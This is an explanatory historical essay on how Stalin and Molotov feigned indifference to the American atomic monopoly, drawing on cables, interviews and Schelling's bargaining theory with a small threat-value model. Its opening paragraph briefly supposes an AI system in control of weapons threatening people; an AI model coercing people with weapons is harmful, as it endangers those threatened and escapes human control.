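# Stalin's Show of Indifference to American Atomic Threats

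## Why did Stalin expect to be threatened with the atomic bomb?

From July 1945 to August 1949, a period historians call the atomic monopoly, only the United States had atomic bombs. Joseph Stalin, who ruled the Soviet Union, and Vyacheslav Molotov, his foreign minister, had the largest army in Europe and some well-placed spies, and they were trying to build a bomb of their own. In the meantime they acted, in public and in negotiations, as if the American bomb did not worry them. This show of indifference was deliberate, whatever the two men felt in private. Whether people could do something similar if an AI system in control of weapons threatened them is a much newer question, and the Soviet case is worth understanding in some detail before applying it there.

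The first puzzle is what Stalin was responding to, because hardly anyone in Washington ever threatened him with the bomb to his face.

### From Trinity to the Soviet test

The American atomic monopoly began on 16 July 1945, when scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, set off the first nuclear explosion in the New Mexico desert, a test code-named Trinity. Eight days later, at the Potsdam Conference of Allied leaders, President Harry Truman guardedly mentioned to Stalin a weapon of unusual force (Pruitt, 2018, *The Hiroshima Bombing Didn't Just End WWII*). An American bomber destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and a second bomb fell on Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan surrendered within a week.

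In 1946 the powers tried and failed to put the bomb under international control. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would run the dangerous stages of atomic production and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system worked. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory while the Americans still had their weapons. The Soviet delegation wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls, which would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check Soviet laboratories. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, finds it striking that between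 Hiroshima and June 1946 the two governments arranged a commission but never discussed what the bomb meant for relations between them.

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes between western Germany and Berlin. The book chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* counts this blockade as the first direct confrontation of the Cold War to involve both countries' armed forces. The blockade lasted until May 1949. On 29 August 1949 Soviet scientists tested an atomic bomb in Kazakhstan, ending the American monopoly.

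### Atomic diplomacy, compellence and deterrence

Atomic diplomacy is the attempt, or suspected attempt, to gain political concessions from possession of the bomb. Holloway, quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), describes it as a hope on one side and a fear on the other, so it can sour relations even if nobody carries it out. An early example of the hope dates from 6 June 1945, before there was a working bomb, when Truman and his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, agreed that any atomic partnership with Moscow would depend on "quid pro quos" in the form of settlements over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria (Burr, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, 2005).

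Compellence means using a threat to make someone do something or give something up, while deterrence means using one to stop someone from acting.

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, made a crude attempt at compellence in September 1945, when the victorious powers' foreign ministers met in London. The Americans wanted a say in Romania and Bulgaria, which the Red Army occupied, but Molotov refused. According to the historian Sergey Radchenko in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, Byrnes warned Molotov that unless the stalling stopped, he would pull an atomic bomb "out of my hip pocket and let you have it". Radchenko treats this as blackmail. It sounds more like a rough joke than an ultimatum, but it was still meant to make Molotov give way.

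For deterrence the best-known example comes from the Berlin crisis. On 15 July 1948 the United States announced that it would send sixty B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima. Any threat in this was of the deterrent kind, since Moscow could satisfy it simply by not starting a war. (The aircraft that arrived could not carry atomic bombs, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, and the American government made little effort to exploit them.)

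The difference between deterrence and compellence matters for everything Stalin and Molotov did, because a government that yields to compellence has to reverse itself in view of its rivals and allies, while one that heeds a deterrent threat can stay where it is and claim it never meant to move. Stalin did not expect an American attack in the 1940s. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Stalin saw the United States demobilising and its people tired of war, and that he thought the next great war was twenty or thirty years off. But Stalin expected American negotiators to try compellence much sooner, by asking for concessions with the bomb as an implied threat.

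### How the Soviet leaders read Hiroshima

Molotov later claimed that the two bombs "were not aimed at Japan but rather at the Soviet Union". He took them as a warning to Moscow of what would follow a wrong move. Stalin's suspicions seem to have started earlier. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, he told his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, straight after Truman's remark at Potsdam that Truman was trying to exert pressure and to dominate.

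Stalin had some reason for this reading, given what he stood to lose in August 1945. At the Yalta Conference in February, Roosevelt and Churchill had promised him southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands, and rights over ports and railways in Manchuria if he joined the war against Japan. He had moved half a million troops across Asia for the attack. If Japan surrendered before they attacked, he might get nothing, so after Hiroshima he brought the attack forward by forty-eight hours. The bombing looked unnecessary to Moscow, since Japan was already losing. Holloway, interviewed for American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, says that the Soviet leadership saw it as a cunning political move to cheat the Soviet Union of its gains in the Far East and make it more compliant when the Allies settled the future of Europe.

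Stalin reportedly told his scientists, "Hiroshima has shaken the whole world. The balance has been broken." That balance had come out of a war that had just killed some 26 or 27 million Soviet people and left the Red Army the strongest force on the continent. Alexander Werth, who reported from Moscow for the *Sunday Times*, found that the news of Hiroshima depressed everybody. Some of the pessimists he met that day told him that the victory over Germany was now "as good as wasted".

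Much of this evidence is recollection, and after decades of Cold War people may well remember the bomb as more plainly anti-Soviet than they thought it at the time. A telegram from September 1946 avoids this problem because it was written at the time. In it, Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told Moscow of American talk of a war against the Soviet Union, with "a threat to use the atomic bomb". But Molotov heavily influenced the telegram, as *The Soviet Union versus the United States* notes, so it is better evidence of what Moscow expected to hear than of what an independent observer had found.

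Molotov's view of the target is disputed. In April 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told Truman that the target had always been Japan, which is hard to reconcile with a bomb built or dropped mainly to frighten Moscow. Historians have disagreed about the motive since the 1960s. According to Burr, Gar Alperovitz holds that anti-Soviet considerations weighed most heavily with Truman and his advisers, whereas Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption he had inherited, that the United States would use the bomb once it had one. An intermediate position is that officials wanted above all to end the war and regarded leverage over Moscow as a bonus. Which view is correct hardly matters for explaining Soviet behaviour, because Stalin acted on his own interpretation of American motives, which he had no way of checking.

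### What Washington hoped for

Some Americans did hope the bomb would give them leverage over Moscow. On 14 May 1945 Stimson told a colleague that in dealing with Moscow the United States held "a royal straight flush". The next day he wrote in his diary that the bomb, if it was ready by the time Truman met Stalin, would be the "master card" of American diplomacy. A week later Truman told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, that he wanted to delay that meeting until July, by which time the scientists would have tested the first device. Alperovitz takes this as proof that Truman planned to bargain with the bomb, but Burr lists other historians who deny that the timing had anything to do with intimidation. Holloway judges that Byrnes also thought he could use the bomb to put political pressure on the Soviet Union.

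American officials hoped to use the bomb as leverage, but Holloway concludes, in the passage that Carnegie Quarterly quotes, that "no clear strategy was devised for using the bomb to win concessions". No official seems to have worked out which demand to attach to the bomb, what would happen if Stalin refused, or how to make the threat of an atomic attack on a recent ally believable. Truman was uneasy about the weapon. He had some hope of international control in the first years, and he kept the arsenal out of the military's hands in peacetime. He waited until September 1948 to approve a policy paper directing the armed forces to be ready to use the bomb. The government is unlikely to have left its generals in doubt for three years if it was preparing to extract concessions by threat.

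Stimson went furthest in changing his mind. By September 1945 he had moved away from his "master card" entry and decided that using the bomb as leverage would not change the Soviet system. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he warned that if the Americans went on negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and so would the Soviet effort to get a bomb. He wanted the United States to make a direct offer to Moscow to stop making bombs and lock away those it had, provided that the British and the Russians agreed to do likewise. He advised specifically against making the approach through a large international body, but the administration then did so.

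The bomb could affect negotiations without anyone mentioning it. On 16 August 1945 Stalin asked Truman to let Soviet troops occupy the northern half of Hokkaido, one of Japan's main islands. Only months before, the US War Department had considered letting the Soviets have all of Hokkaido and even part of Honshu. Truman now refused outright, and Stalin called off a landing his admirals had already planned. Radchenko thinks that Hiroshima gave Truman the confidence to refuse, and that Truman did not need to threaten anybody because having the bomb implied the threat. But he thinks Stalin backed down to protect what he had been promised at Yalta, not because of the bomb. Still, Stalin thought his request was modest, and a man so suspicious could easily have attributed the refusal to the bomb.

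American officials were less discreet than their president. In 1948 *Newsweek* printed remarks by General George Kenney, the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the atomic bombers. On 9 June, two weeks before the Berlin blockade, the Soviet embassy formally protested that the article set out a plan to destroy Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and other cities. So the Soviets did hear threatening talk, but it came from generals and magazines rather than from Truman or his envoys making a demand.

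Holloway doubts that American tact could have prevented the whole problem. He thinks that a frank word to Stalin before Hiroshima might have made what followed somewhat less bitter. But even if Truman's government had renounced atomic diplomacy entirely, he argues in the book, the bomb would still have existed, and Stalin and Molotov would still have counted it in the balance of power. On this view, Stalin expected a threat because of what the Americans were now able to do, and stray remarks by Byrnes and others confirmed what he already believed.

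### The crash programme

On 11 September 1945, three weeks after Stalin signed the decree, Stimson told Truman that the Soviet Union might already have begun a secret arms race.

The Soviet Union had had an atomic project since September 1942, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, but it was small. Holloway estimates that it employed no more than about a thousand people in May 1945, when Kurchatov and Beria were asking for another 400. The decree of 20 August 1945 made the project the state's first priority. It created a nine-member Special Committee under Beria, which included two scientists, and a directorate to build and run the plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" and not to spare expense. He put speed before elegance, remarking at the same meeting that all great inventions, like the steam locomotive, were crude at first.

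The worst bottleneck was uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its supply would come from. A search party in defeated Germany found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors located large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Although the war had left the western half of the country in ruins, the Soviet atomic project employed over 600,000 people by 1951, according to official figures. Around 200,000 of them mined in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and more than 200,000 worked in construction.

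Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans later dropped on Nagasaki. Kurchatov's team copied the design because that was the quickest way to build a bomb. Carnegie Quarterly reports estimates that the Soviet Union would have needed until 1951 or 1952 to build one without espionage.

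The scale of the Soviet bomb project does not by itself prove that Stalin was terrified. Radchenko argues that Stalin wanted the bomb chiefly as a mark of great-power status and thought less of its military use, while the historian Vladislav Zubok concludes that Stalin believed only a similar force could deter the Americans from using theirs again. On either account he needed time. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Soviet policy after Hiroshima had two priorities: to build a bomb as fast as possible and, in the meantime, to deny the United States any diplomatic advantage from its own. Kurchatov had at first promised results in 1947, but the bomb came two years late, so Stalin and Molotov had to rely for two more years on their show of indifference to counter the American bomb.

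## What did Stalin and Molotov do to appear unafraid?

Stalin began his show of indifference thirteen days before Hiroshima, in a brief conversation with Truman. Over the next six years, he and Molotov kept it up for various audiences at conferences and in newspaper interviews and speeches. Cables or minutes written within a day or so record some of these acts, but the only evidence for others is what the participants remembered years later.

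### Potsdam, July 1945

At first, neither Truman nor Churchill wanted to tell Stalin about the bomb. Stimson argued that keeping quiet at Potsdam and then using the weapon soon afterwards might damage frankness among the three allies. The success of the Trinity test changed their minds. In *How Much Did Stalin Know?*, Gordin quotes Stimson's diary on Churchill, who was now "rather inclined to use it as an argument in our favor in the negotiations".

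At about half past seven on the evening of 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin during a pause in the talks. He left his interpreter, Charles Bohlen, behind so that the news would not seem momentous. By Truman's account, he mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and Stalin replied that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. Stalin asked no questions, then or the next day.

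Nobody seems to have made an official record of the conversation. The State Department's *Editor's Note* sets out four accounts of it, all from memoirs. They are not all independent, because Byrnes and Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, were repeating what Truman had told them. Churchill watched from about five yards away and thought Stalin looked delighted, but he did not hear the words. Molotov remembered standing with the two leaders, although Gordin points out that nobody else in the room noticed him. The accounts differ on whether Stalin seemed pleased or merely uninterested, but none describes him showing alarm, and they are probably right about that.

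Stalin had known of the American project about three years longer than Truman had, but the Americans took his calm for ignorance. The Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note* reproduces a handwritten note in which Truman boasted that Stalin had not understood the hint. In 1959 Truman still insisted that Stalin had known "no more about it than the man in the moon". Byrnes had expected questions the following day. In his 1947 memoirs, he supposed that the Russians thought it improper to ask about other people's weapons because they were secretive about their own.

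Stalin had two reasons to look bored. A well-informed question might have led the Americans to his spies, and a worried one would have shown Truman that the bomb gave him leverage over Moscow. Stalin reportedly gave the second reason himself. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, he complained to Beria about Truman's pressure and then remarked that the bomb was working for Truman. The chapter also quotes him as calling blackmail and intimidation unacceptable, and adding, "We therefore gave no grounds for thinking that anything could intimidate us." Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who was at Potsdam, recalled that Stalin told Molotov the same evening that they must talk to Kurchatov about speeding up the work. These too are recollections, though they fit Stalin's decision in August to order the crash programme.

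Stalin's calm at Potsdam could hardly convince Truman that he was brave if Truman thought Stalin had not understood what the weapon was. After Hiroshima this was no longer a problem, because everyone knew. On 7 August Molotov told Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, "You Americans can keep a secret when you want to", and Harriman noticed "something like a smirk".

### London, September 1945

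The foreign ministers met in London on 11 September to draft peace treaties with Germany's former allies in Europe. Byrnes had just had a long talk with Stimson and, according to October minutes from the State Department (1945), had begged him not to recommend that Truman raise international consultation on the bomb, saying that nobody yet knew enough about atomic energy or the future state of the world. He went to London with the American atomic monopoly intact and nothing to offer Molotov in return for it. The Department of Energy's history of the period calls the conference a disaster for any hope that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with.

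Molotov brought up the bomb himself, asking Byrnes at one tense moment whether he had one "in his side pocket". By joking first, Molotov turned a threat that worked best unspoken into banter. Byrnes could have denied the threat, but he joined in with his line about pulling a bomb out of his hip pocket.

Stories like this call for some caution because they tended to be embellished as they were retold. In one that circulated in London clubs in January 1947, Molotov asked Byrnes how many atom bombs it would take to destroy Belgium. Papers Past's *A Molotov-Byrnes Tale*, a newspaper correspondent's report, repeats the story but calls it "manifestly quite apocryphal".

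The cables between Stalin and Molotov are much better evidence. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) includes long extracts from the copies in Stalin's archive. Molotov reported at least daily, and Stalin sent back instructions he had dictated or written himself. On 12 September Stalin told him to make no concessions over Romania, whose pro-Soviet government the Americans and British refused to recognise. The next day he added that the meeting might end without major decisions, and that "we should not be afraid of such an outcome either".

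Molotov had meanwhile let France and China join the discussion of all the peace treaties, though without a vote on all of them. He thought this a trivial concession, but Stalin, who preferred to deal with the Americans and British alone, sent him a furious reprimand on 21 September and dropped the familiar form of address. The next day Molotov announced that he could not go on discussing the treaties unless the ministers corrected their "mistake". Byrnes and Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, were baffled. Truman and Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, appealed directly to Stalin, without success.

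On 26 September Byrnes offered a compromise. Stalin replied to Molotov on the 27th that the Allies were "pressing on you to break your will" and that he should display "complete adamancy". Molotov was not to move even if the Americans made a concession to draw one from the Soviets. Stalin wrote that a failed conference would be a failure for Byrnes, and that there was no need to grieve over it.

Molotov (1945) replied the next day in *Telegram from Foreign Affairs of the USSR, V.M. Molotov to the Chairman*, agreeing that it was better to let the conference fail "than to make significant concessions to Byrnes". But he also proposed that the Americans recognise Romania and Bulgaria and promise an early date for an Allied council to supervise the occupation of Japan. If they gave way on either the Balkans or Japan, he thought the Soviet side should negotiate. He also believed he had leverage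 because Byrnes wanted to go home with a success.

Neither man mentions the bomb in this telegram or in the other London cables that Pechatnov quotes. Pechatnov still concludes that Stalin saw toughness as the best way to devalue the new American "atomic ace", and *The Soviet Union versus the United States* also says that Molotov deliberately took a hard line to show that the bomb would not intimidate him. Both readings are plausible, given what Stalin expected from Washington. But even without the bomb, Stalin would have had reasons to be stubborn about Romania and about who drafted the treaties. The cables are strong evidence that he ordered Molotov to treat the negotiations as a test of will, but weaker evidence that the bomb was the pressure he had in mind.

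Moscow knew that Americans were connecting the bomb to the London meeting. That October, a digest from the Soviet news agency TASS, now in the Wilson Center's collection, reported that Senator Carl Hatch of New Mexico had wondered aloud what influence the bomb had had on the talks.

When Bevin compared Molotov's methods with Hitler's at the conference, Molotov headed for the door and came back only after Bevin had apologised. On 2 October Molotov warned Stalin of an open anti-Soviet move by the Allies. Stalin told him to take it easy, because "We will lose nothing, only they will." The conference ended without even a final communiqué. Stalin also cancelled Marshal Zhukov's imminent goodwill visit to the United States, supposedly because Zhukov was ill, but the American embassy reported that he had gone to the theatre on the evening he should have left.

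### Moscow, December 1945

Stalin also cared how his own officials behaved. In November, Molotov had *Pravda* print a speech in which Churchill praised Stalin. Stalin complained by cable that too many people in authority fell into "infantile ecstasy" when a Churchill or a Truman praised them and lost heart when one criticised them. A few weeks later, foreign newspapers credited Molotov with relaxing the censorship of their correspondents. Stalin then told three senior colleagues that he could no longer regard Molotov as his first deputy, and had them read the message aloud to Molotov. They reported that Molotov had shed some tears.

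After frightening Molotov thoroughly, Stalin forgave him in a cable on 9 December. He accused Molotov of having given in at one point to American pressure and intimidation, and said that nothing serious could come of dealing with the United States and Britain "if we begin to give in to intimidation or betray uncertainty". The right policy was "tenacity and steadfastness". The cable is probably the closest thing to a written rule for the show of indifference, and it is useful evidence because it was private and written at the time. In it, Stalin forbade both making concessions and letting the other side see hesitation. He credited the policy with results, since Byrnes had just proposed a new conference in Moscow without France and China.

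Byrnes wanted to begin that conference with atomic energy, but Molotov asked to move it to the end of the agenda. The simplest explanation is that he was continuing the display of indifference. Ministers normally take their most urgent business first, so a Soviet delegation that hurried to discuss the bomb would have looked worried about it. The delay also let Molotov try to settle the Balkans first, as a separate matter. If the Americans had opened with an offer of atomic cooperation, they could have asked for something in Romania or Bulgaria in exchange.

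Molotov seems to have thought atomic energy important once the ministers began discussing it. Byrnes was proposing a United Nations commission on the subject. According to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945), taken on 23 December, Byrnes agreed that the commission should report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Molotov wanted the commission to work under the Council's direction as well. He argued that security was the chief question in atomic energy and that it would be impossible to explain why the ministers had bypassed the Council. Bevin offered a compromise under which the Council could send the commission special instructions on security matters, and Byrnes accepted it. Molotov said he would consider it, then kept repeating his case until they postponed the question. The Americans took these minutes, but they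 had no obvious reason to exaggerate his persistence. He was evidently prepared to bargain hard over the bomb as long as he did not appear to be in a hurry.

The Soviet government did agree to the commission, which Pechatnov counts among its concessions at Moscow. By accepting small changes in the Romanian and Bulgarian governments, it also opened the way for the West to recognize both, so the Kremlin was satisfied with the conference.

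At a Kremlin reception on Christmas Eve, Molotov made another joke about pockets. He invited James Conant, the president of Harvard, who had come as an adviser on the bomb, to show the guests the bomb in his waistcoat pocket. Stalin cut Molotov off, said the bomb was "too serious a matter to joke about", and praised the scientists who had built it. The story comes from people who were there. Bohlen, who published his version in 1973, thought he had watched Stalin change Soviet policy on the spot without consulting Molotov, his deputy. Other guests wondered whether the two had staged it. Pechatnov leans towards Bohlen's view because Stalin had been humiliating Molotov for weeks, though he notes that Stalin had privately taken the bomb seriously since at least August. Either way, Stalin seemed to respect the bomb without fearing it, which was harder to do by joking.

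### The Werth interview, September 1946

On 17 September 1946 Alexander Werth, the *Sunday Times* correspondent who had described Moscow's gloom after Hiroshima, sent Stalin a list of questions. Stalin could choose every word of his answers. The Soviet press printed them a week later, so they were meant for Soviet readers as well as British and American ones. Durbrow (1946) cabled a translation to Washington the same day in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State*.

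Werth began by asking about the danger of a new war. Stalin denied that there was any, and said that certain people in the West were raising a furor about war partly to frighten "naive politicians" among their partners into making greater concessions. This is a fair description of compellence, although Stalin did not connect it with the bomb. Anyone who read the interview from the beginning would have been told that war scares were a bargaining trick before reaching the atomic question.

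Near the end of his questions, Werth asked whether Stalin believed that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb was one of the main threats to peace. "I do not believe atom bomb to be such a serious force", Stalin answered, "as certain politicians are inclined to consider it." (The embassy left out the articles to save words.) Stalin denied only that the bomb was as serious a force as some politicians thought, and did not say how dangerous he considered it. He presumably meant the politicians who hoped to bargain with it.

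"Atom bombs are designed to frighten the weak-nerved", Stalin continued, turning from the bomb's physical effects to the character of the people it threatened. If it frightened only people with weak nerves, then giving in to it meant admitting to weak nerves, and a foreign minister or an ally who advised caution would have to worry about looking weak. Stalin was also telling the Americans that he understood what they were trying to do. The translation in his *Answers to the Questions Posed by A. Werth* (1946), made from his collected works, has bombs "set aside for" frightening such people, which is clumsier but means the same.

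Stalin said that bombs "cannot determine the outcome of war" because they were "utterly insufficient" for that. In English this could mean that there were too few bombs or that no number would be enough, and neither translation makes clear which he meant. Either way, it was the most defensible part of his answer. American planners also assumed that an atomic air offensive could not defeat the Soviet Union without a land campaign to follow, and Stalin had told foreign communists much the same in private. The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because a weapon that fails to win a war may still destroy several cities.

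Stalin had just told his readers that the bomb was mainly good for scaring nervous people, but in the next sentence he conceded that the monopoly was dangerous: "Of course, the monopolistic possession of the secret of atom bomb creates a threat". Perhaps he thought nobody would believe a flat denial from the ruler of the country the bomb was most likely to fall on. He may also have needed to acknowledge the threat because he went on to discuss prohibition, and there would be little point in prohibiting a harmless weapon.

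Stalin finished by naming "at least two remedies": the monopoly "cannot long continue", and "use of atom bomb will be prohibited". He gave no date for either prediction. The first depended on Kurchatov's laboratories, which he did not mention. The second depended on an agreement that governments had so far failed to reach, so his confidence in it was at least partly for show.

The rest of the interview was friendly. Stalin said that he believed "unqualifiedly" in lasting cooperation with the Western democracies and that he would never use Germany against them. He offered no concessions to bring this cooperation about. A reader in London could take him for a reasonable man in no hurry, which was probably the impression he intended.

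### From "No" to "no longer a secret"

Hugh Baillie, the president of the American news agency United Press, sent Stalin a longer list of questions in October. Many of the replies in Stalin's (1946) *Answers to the Questions of Mr. H. Bailey*, which misspells Baillie's name, are a few words long. Asked whether tension with the United States had increased, Stalin replied "No." Asked how the Soviet government regarded the American warships in the Mediterranean, he replied "Indifferently." When asked about the most serious threat to peace, he named Churchill and like-minded Americans and did not mention the bomb.

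Baillie also asked whether Russia had an atomic bomb, and Stalin again said no. This admission shows that, at this stage, he was claiming to be unafraid without pretending to have a bomb. He referred Baillie to what he had told Werth for his opinion of the weapon, and said he wanted strict international control. In the same interview he said there were sixty Soviet divisions in Germany and the countries to the east and south, soon to be reduced to forty. He offered this as evidence of demobilisation, but it would also have reminded American readers of the troops already in place.

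Molotov was less relaxed when he addressed the United Nations General Assembly a few days later. He ridiculed people who relied on an atomic monopoly, and warned that one side's atomic bombs might be met by the other side's atomic bombs and something else as well. He could only have been speaking of the future. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* quotes his explanation, given many years later, that he had wanted to "make our people feel more or less confident". This is an old man's flattering recollection, but it is believable because Soviet citizens had just come through a catastrophic war and could read in the newspapers about a possible next one.

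Molotov went further in November 1947. In a speech at the Bolshoi Theatre for the anniversary of the revolution, he mocked American expansionists for their "new religion" of faith in the secret of the atom bomb, which he said had "long since ceased to be a secret". Time's *ATOMIC AGE* described party officials beaming at one another with relief, as if to say that they now had the bomb too, while American editors gave the speech the kind of headlines they usually kept for disasters.

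Molotov had chosen the word "secret" well, because it kept his statement close to the truth. The American government had published the bomb's scientific principles in the Smyth report in August 1945, and American scientists had been saying for two years that others would catch up. *Time* pointed this out and added that the Soviet Union might still lack the technological know-how to make a bomb. Molotov's listeners took him to mean that it already had one, but the first Soviet bomb was almost two years away. The *Manchester Guardian* thought the Russians "would like us to shake in our shoes" and suspected that their tone showed more weakness than strength.

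People in diplomatic circles were evidently repeating something like Molotov's claim two years before he made it in a speech. In late 1945 an unidentified informant told an Irish diplomat, whose report the Royal Irish Academy has published, that the Russians knew everything about the bomb except how to put the parts together, and expected to work that out within months. The informant said they regarded Western atomic policy as a not very intelligent effort at "power politics". The account is third-hand, and the estimate of months was wrong.

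In 1948 the Soviet leaders had a chance to react to real aircraft, when the B-29s flew to Britain during the Berlin blockade, and they made almost no response. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* suggests that they probably knew the gesture was empty. They had also assumed all along that the Americans would use atomic weapons if it came to war, so the bombers gave them no new information. This looks like indifference, but very likely Stalin and Molotov did not have to act much. (They did not ignore everything, as their protest over General Kenney's remarks had shown that June.)

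### The campaign against atomic weapons

Stalin's government worked toward the second of his remedies, prohibition, as well as predicting it. From 1946 Andrei Zhdanov, effectively Stalin's second in command, ran a public campaign against the bomb. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* quotes Gordin, who says the campaign was meant to embarrass the Americans so that they would not use their advantage, and to persuade the Soviet Union's client states that they could do without a Soviet bomb for the time being.

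Stalin and Molotov could use speeches to belittle what the bomb would do to the Soviet Union. They had no way to retaliate in kind, but they could use the campaign to try to ensure that an American president who used the bomb would lose the support of voters and allied governments. Allied opinion had some direct military importance because the B-29 could not reach Soviet targets from the United States. The bombers needed bases abroad, and a government whose citizens regarded the bomb as a crime might hesitate to provide them.

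The campaigners' message fit awkwardly with what Stalin had told Werth. They wanted people to see the bomb as uniquely horrible, while a leader trying to look unafraid wants to treat it as one more weapon. The two positions did not strictly contradict each other, since a weapon can be monstrous and still fail to win wars, and Soviet spokesmen used whichever suited the occasion. The campaigners did not mention that the Soviet Union was building its own bomb.

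The Soviet-backed world peace movement issued its best-known document, the Stockholm Appeal, in March 1950, after the American atomic monopoly had ended. A committee of the movement, meeting in Stockholm under the French physicist and communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, called for an unconditional ban on atomic weapons under strict international control. The appeal also declared that the first government to use such a weapon against any country would commit a crime against humanity. Its organisers later claimed hundreds of millions of signatures. Many came from the Soviet Union and its allies, where people could hardly refuse to sign, and these would have troubled an American president much less than the signatures from France and Italy.

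The Appeal's phrase about first use suited Moscow very well. If the Red Army invaded Western Europe with tanks and the Americans replied with atomic bombs, the Americans would be the criminals under the Appeal. Many people who signed it weren't thinking of such a scenario and just did not want another Hiroshima.

### The secret test and the *Pravda* interview

Stalin said nothing about it when Soviet scientists tested their first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris, and on 23 September Truman announced that an atomic explosion had taken place in the Soviet Union. TASS replied two days later that the country was carrying out large construction works, which required a good deal of blasting. It also recalled Molotov's speech of November 1947, claimed that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of atomic weapons since then, and said there was no reason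 for alarm.

Although the Soviet government had worked hard for the bomb, it hid its first test, perhaps because Stalin wanted time to build an arsenal before the Americans knew that he had started. Celebrating a first test in 1949 would also have meant admitting that Molotov's 1947 hint was a bluff. By treating the explosion as old news, TASS protected that bluff and even enlarged it, since "secret" now plainly meant the weapon itself. This also kept up the tone of unconcern, because the end of the American monopoly could not be a great event if the monopoly had never mattered much.

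Stalin did not openly confirm a test until 6 October 1951, in another set of written answers, published in *Pravda* after foreign newspapers had made a fuss about a new Soviet explosion. He said that one type of atom bomb had recently been tested and that there would be more tests, of bombs of various calibres. In *Prohibition of Atomic Weapons* (1951), Stalin again finds no grounds for alarm. He said the people complaining in Washington wanted the United States to have "unlimited power to intimidate and blackmail other countries" and were annoyed to have lost the monopoly.

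When Stalin answered Werth in 1946, he said that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Now he argued that because the Americans had repeatedly refused to ban the bombs, they would use them if they attacked, and that this had "compelled" the Soviet Union to have the bomb too, so that it could meet an aggressor "fully prepared". He had also once treated ending the American monopoly and banning the bomb as separate remedies, but now he said that the bomb's supporters might accept a ban only when they saw that they were "no longer monopolists".

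## Why would hiding fear weaken a threat?

When Stalin told Molotov in London to display "complete adamancy", he assumed the Americans would press harder if they saw a nervous opponent. He never set this out as a theory, but economists and political scientists began to about ten years later, mostly to work out how the United States could make its own threats believable. Their reasoning also covers what the target of a threat can do.

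In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) separates two things that people call threats. A government that says it will fight if attacked is only reporting what it would do anyway. But a union that threatens to strike over a few cents would rather not strike, because a strike would hurt both sides. It makes the threat only because it hopes the employer will give in.

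A threat like the union's does the threatener little harm when it works and a lot when it fails, so a sensible threatener has to guess beforehand whether the target will yield. Coercion requires the enemy's cooperation, in the sense that the target makes the final choice. According to Biddle, in *Coercion Theory* (2020), American officers tend to dislike this idea because they would rather keep the initiative themselves. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, concludes in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) that successful blackmail is an art that logic alone cannot settle, because each side's payoffs and risks are subjective estimates.

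In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling uses the plot of Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure* to illustrate why a target might want to hide what it fears. Angelo, governing in the Duke's absence, holds a man he means to execute but has no reason to torture. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo demands that she sleep with him. She refuses, and he threatens to have her brother tortured unless she submits. Torture became useful to Angelo only when he met someone who would give something up to prevent it. If the sister had never made herself known, he would have had nobody to threaten. A government that looks frightened of a weapon similarly reveals that it might make concessions to avoid an attack.

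### A small model

A little algebra shows how much a target can gain by hiding its fear. The numbers below are illustrative and are not estimates for Truman or Stalin.

Suppose that a threatener gains G if the target yields and loses K if the target defies it. K is whatever defiance costs the threatener, either because it carries out a threat that hurts it too or because it backs down and looks foolish. Let p be the threatener's estimate of the chance that the target will yield. Making the threat is then worth, on average,

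pG − (1 − p)K.

Doing nothing is worth zero, so the threat is worth making when p is greater than K/(G + K). Schelling derives an equivalent condition in the book, with the gain set at 1. In his version, a threat can fail for any reason, including a garbled message or a mistake about what the target wants.

If G is 10 and K is 5, the threshold is 5/15, or one third, so the threatener can gain on average even when defiance is more likely than compliance.

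Suppose that out of 100 possible targets, 60 would yield to a threat and 40 would resist whatever happened. The threatener knows these proportions but cannot tell which target is which, except that only the 60 ever show fear. A target that shows fear is therefore certain to yield, and threatening it is worth the full 10. The likelihood that a calm target would yield depends on how many of the 60 are hiding their fear.

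| Frightened targets who hide it | All calm targets | Chance that a calm one would yield | Average value of threatening a calm one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0% | −5 |
| 20 | 60 | 33% | 0 |
| 30 | 70 | 43% | +1.4 |
| 60 | 100 | 60% | +4 |

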